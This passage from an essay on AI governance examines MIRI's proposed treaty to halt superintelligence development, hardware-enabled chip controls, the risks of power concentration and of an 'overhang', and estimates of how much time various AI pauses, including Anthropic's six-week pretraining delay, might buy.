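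The United States and China would initially run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have stopped governments from using a veto to avoid punishment. Since neither country trusts the other, each would also check compliance itself. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could take direct action to disrupt a project, though MIRI leaves open what form. Carlsmith suggests that countries might build approved data centres where others could easily attack them, so that everyone knows a violation could be stopped.

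This is fairer than the nuclear bargain in one way, because the two leading powers would accept the same ban as everybody else. Countries outside the agreement would still have to live with rules they had not accepted.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its proposed treaty doesn't exist, and suggests building up to the treaty in stages. It thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. One reason was that running the models of the time didn't seem to advance superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training.

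That has probably changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from AI itself. If so, an agreement signed today would also have to control what existing models do. MIRI warned that this would require more intrusive inspections and didn't know how difficult it would be.

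The treaty also depends heavily on the chip chokepoint, which it is supposed to outlast. Its research restrictions would make the chokepoint last longer, but members would still need chips to be hard to make. Knowledge of how to build superintelligence safely would eventually replace the chokepoint. MIRI's conditions for ending the halt include a field of safety research with years of success.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

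A holder has little say over how a buyer uses an ordinary chip. A chip with suitable security hardware could report roughly where it is or provide evidence of the kind of training it has done. It could also block connections to unapproved chips, keep its speed below a set limit, or stop after a certain amount of work until the holder renews its permission.

If chips needed regularly renewed permission to run, the holder could keep setting conditions after selling them, and an outsider could no longer rely on a stockpile. Suppose an outsider has 100,000 ordinary chips and a fifth of those still working wear out each year. If the holder stops selling, the outsider still has 80,000 working chips after one year and about 33,000 after five. If every chip needs new permission each month, the holder can stop them all within a month.

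Such chips could also make restraint less intrusive. MIRI wants to develop them because finer control would let people use more chips for harmless work with fewer inspections. A hospital could keep its computers in its own building if the chips made it possible to verify that nobody was using them for a large training run.

But a power to switch off chips could be used for more than enforcing one narrow ban. Whoever held it could threaten a country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute, and buyers who feared this would have a strong reason to develop their own chips. Under MIRI's draft, the council would control any remote shutdown. Neither the United States nor China could then use it alone, which would reassure those two countries more than the rest.

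In November 2025, MIRI considered current chips too insecure for inspectors to rely on remote checks. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, had estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against governments that might cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. MIRI had seen no significant progress since the report, so it applied the same two-to-five-year estimate from late 2025.

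MIRI hopes that adding the new mechanisms to existing chips would then take one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. That would bring the total to three to seven years, with the work finishing between late 2028 and late 2032. Replacing the chips with new ones might take about four years instead of one or two.

In the earlier example, a cap the size of Horinger lasted about four and a half years at the slowest rate of improvement in algorithms. Secure chips would therefore arrive in time only if development went well and governments agreed quickly. This is a good reason to begin with human inspectors, who need no new technology to count chips and watch a building. The bill before Congress that would require companies to track advanced chips after export is a much smaller step, since knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal how it is used.

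### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith supports serious work on restraining AI but thinks it could make things worse. The greatest worry is that it would concentrate power.

Carlsmith sees less danger of this within one country. America's aviation regulator judges whether planes are safe but doesn't build any, and several companies compete to make them. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. A government that wanted approval for its next AI model would have to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors, some of whom might work for its rival. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything and merging their projects, but then one project would control the most powerful AI. Or one country could gain military superiority and impose the rules on everyone else, which might be worse.

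MIRI had already replied to this kind of objection. It expects a private company to build superintelligence if there is no halt, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it. A halt would give everyone time to set up better institutions. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and suggests expiry dates, transparency and several independent overseers as safeguards.

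The reply is a good reason to prefer a halt over a race that one company wins, but it is less helpful about what happens when the halt ends. MIRI suggests that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a globally monitored AI project, which could bring back the problem of who controls it.

Restraint could also help authoritarian states. An agreement could in principle freeze everyone in place, but Carlsmith expects that in practice democracies might lose some or all of their lead, for example by regulating their own companies while their rivals carry on, or by sharing secrets that help those rivals catch up. MIRI admits that its treaty would give up America's technological lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues for slowing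 down instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. This answers much of the objection, since the United States can withdraw its offer to pause. But the negotiators would have to work fast. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

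Carlsmith's third worry is an "overhang", a build-up of progress that people release all at once when restraint ends. Suppose an agreement limited training but allowed research to continue, and algorithms improved threefold each year. After five years, the same chips could do 243 times as much. A society that had seen little change during the pause might then have to adapt to all of that progress within months.

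MIRI's restrictions on research would reduce the overhang, and its council could limit the production of new chips. But Carlsmith finds the research restrictions alarming, because ensuring that nobody anywhere is improving algorithms would take far more surveillance than counting chips. Reducing the overhang could therefore worsen the concentration of power.

Carlsmith prefers rules that let development continue in stages, with evidence of safety required before each one. Progress would then reach society in smaller steps. This depends on the rivals finding a way to judge each other's evidence without giving away their secrets, the same problem that pushed them towards a single project.

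### What a pause buys

Anthropic doesn't control the supply of chips, but it is one of the few companies that can train a leading AI model, and it recently showed what one such company might achieve by pausing alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its files better. No safety incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

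According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate also leaves out some of the benefit. Six weeks of work on security could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrived no later than it otherwise would. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

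Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep working with the previous model. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

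The table compares these delays with larger proposals.

| Measure | Time it might buy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 2 to 5 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months |
| The United States stops alone | About 6 months |
| 15 per cent limit on compute for improving AI | About 1 year |
| The United States and China stop, but don't stop others | About 2 years |
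| A large coalition controls compute | At least a few years |
| Plan A | 10 years |
| MIRI's treaty | Potentially decades |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Some are estimates of how much later a particular kind of AI would arrive, others are estimates of how soon a rival would catch up, and the last two are goals. All of them are guesses about something that has never happened. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a pause gains more time when it covers more of the work and more of the people who could do it.

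Even the most ambitious proposal on this list would last far less time than a long reflection, which might take centuries or more. A reflection of 1,000 years would need about 33 handovers if each arrangement lasted 30 years. If each handover had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 33 would succeed would be about 18 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each handover would need a 99.7 per cent chance of success.

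Waiting also exposes people to other dangers. Carlsmith uses an illustrative risk of 0.1 per cent a year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins humanity's prospects. At that rate, a delay of a few years is easily worthwhile if each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by a percentage point. But over 1,000 years, the total background risk reaches about 63 per cent. The annual risk would have to fall to about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure to keep that total below 10 per cent. This is why Ord's sequence puts safety before the reflection.

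Safe superintelligence might lower that risk, and Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake. But superintelligence could also run the automated industry that would end most material chokepoints, so a halt on AI would help preserve the other chokepoints only while the halt lasted. Any rules meant to keep people from rushing to the stars would have to be in force before the halt ended, and able to work without scarce chips or rockets.
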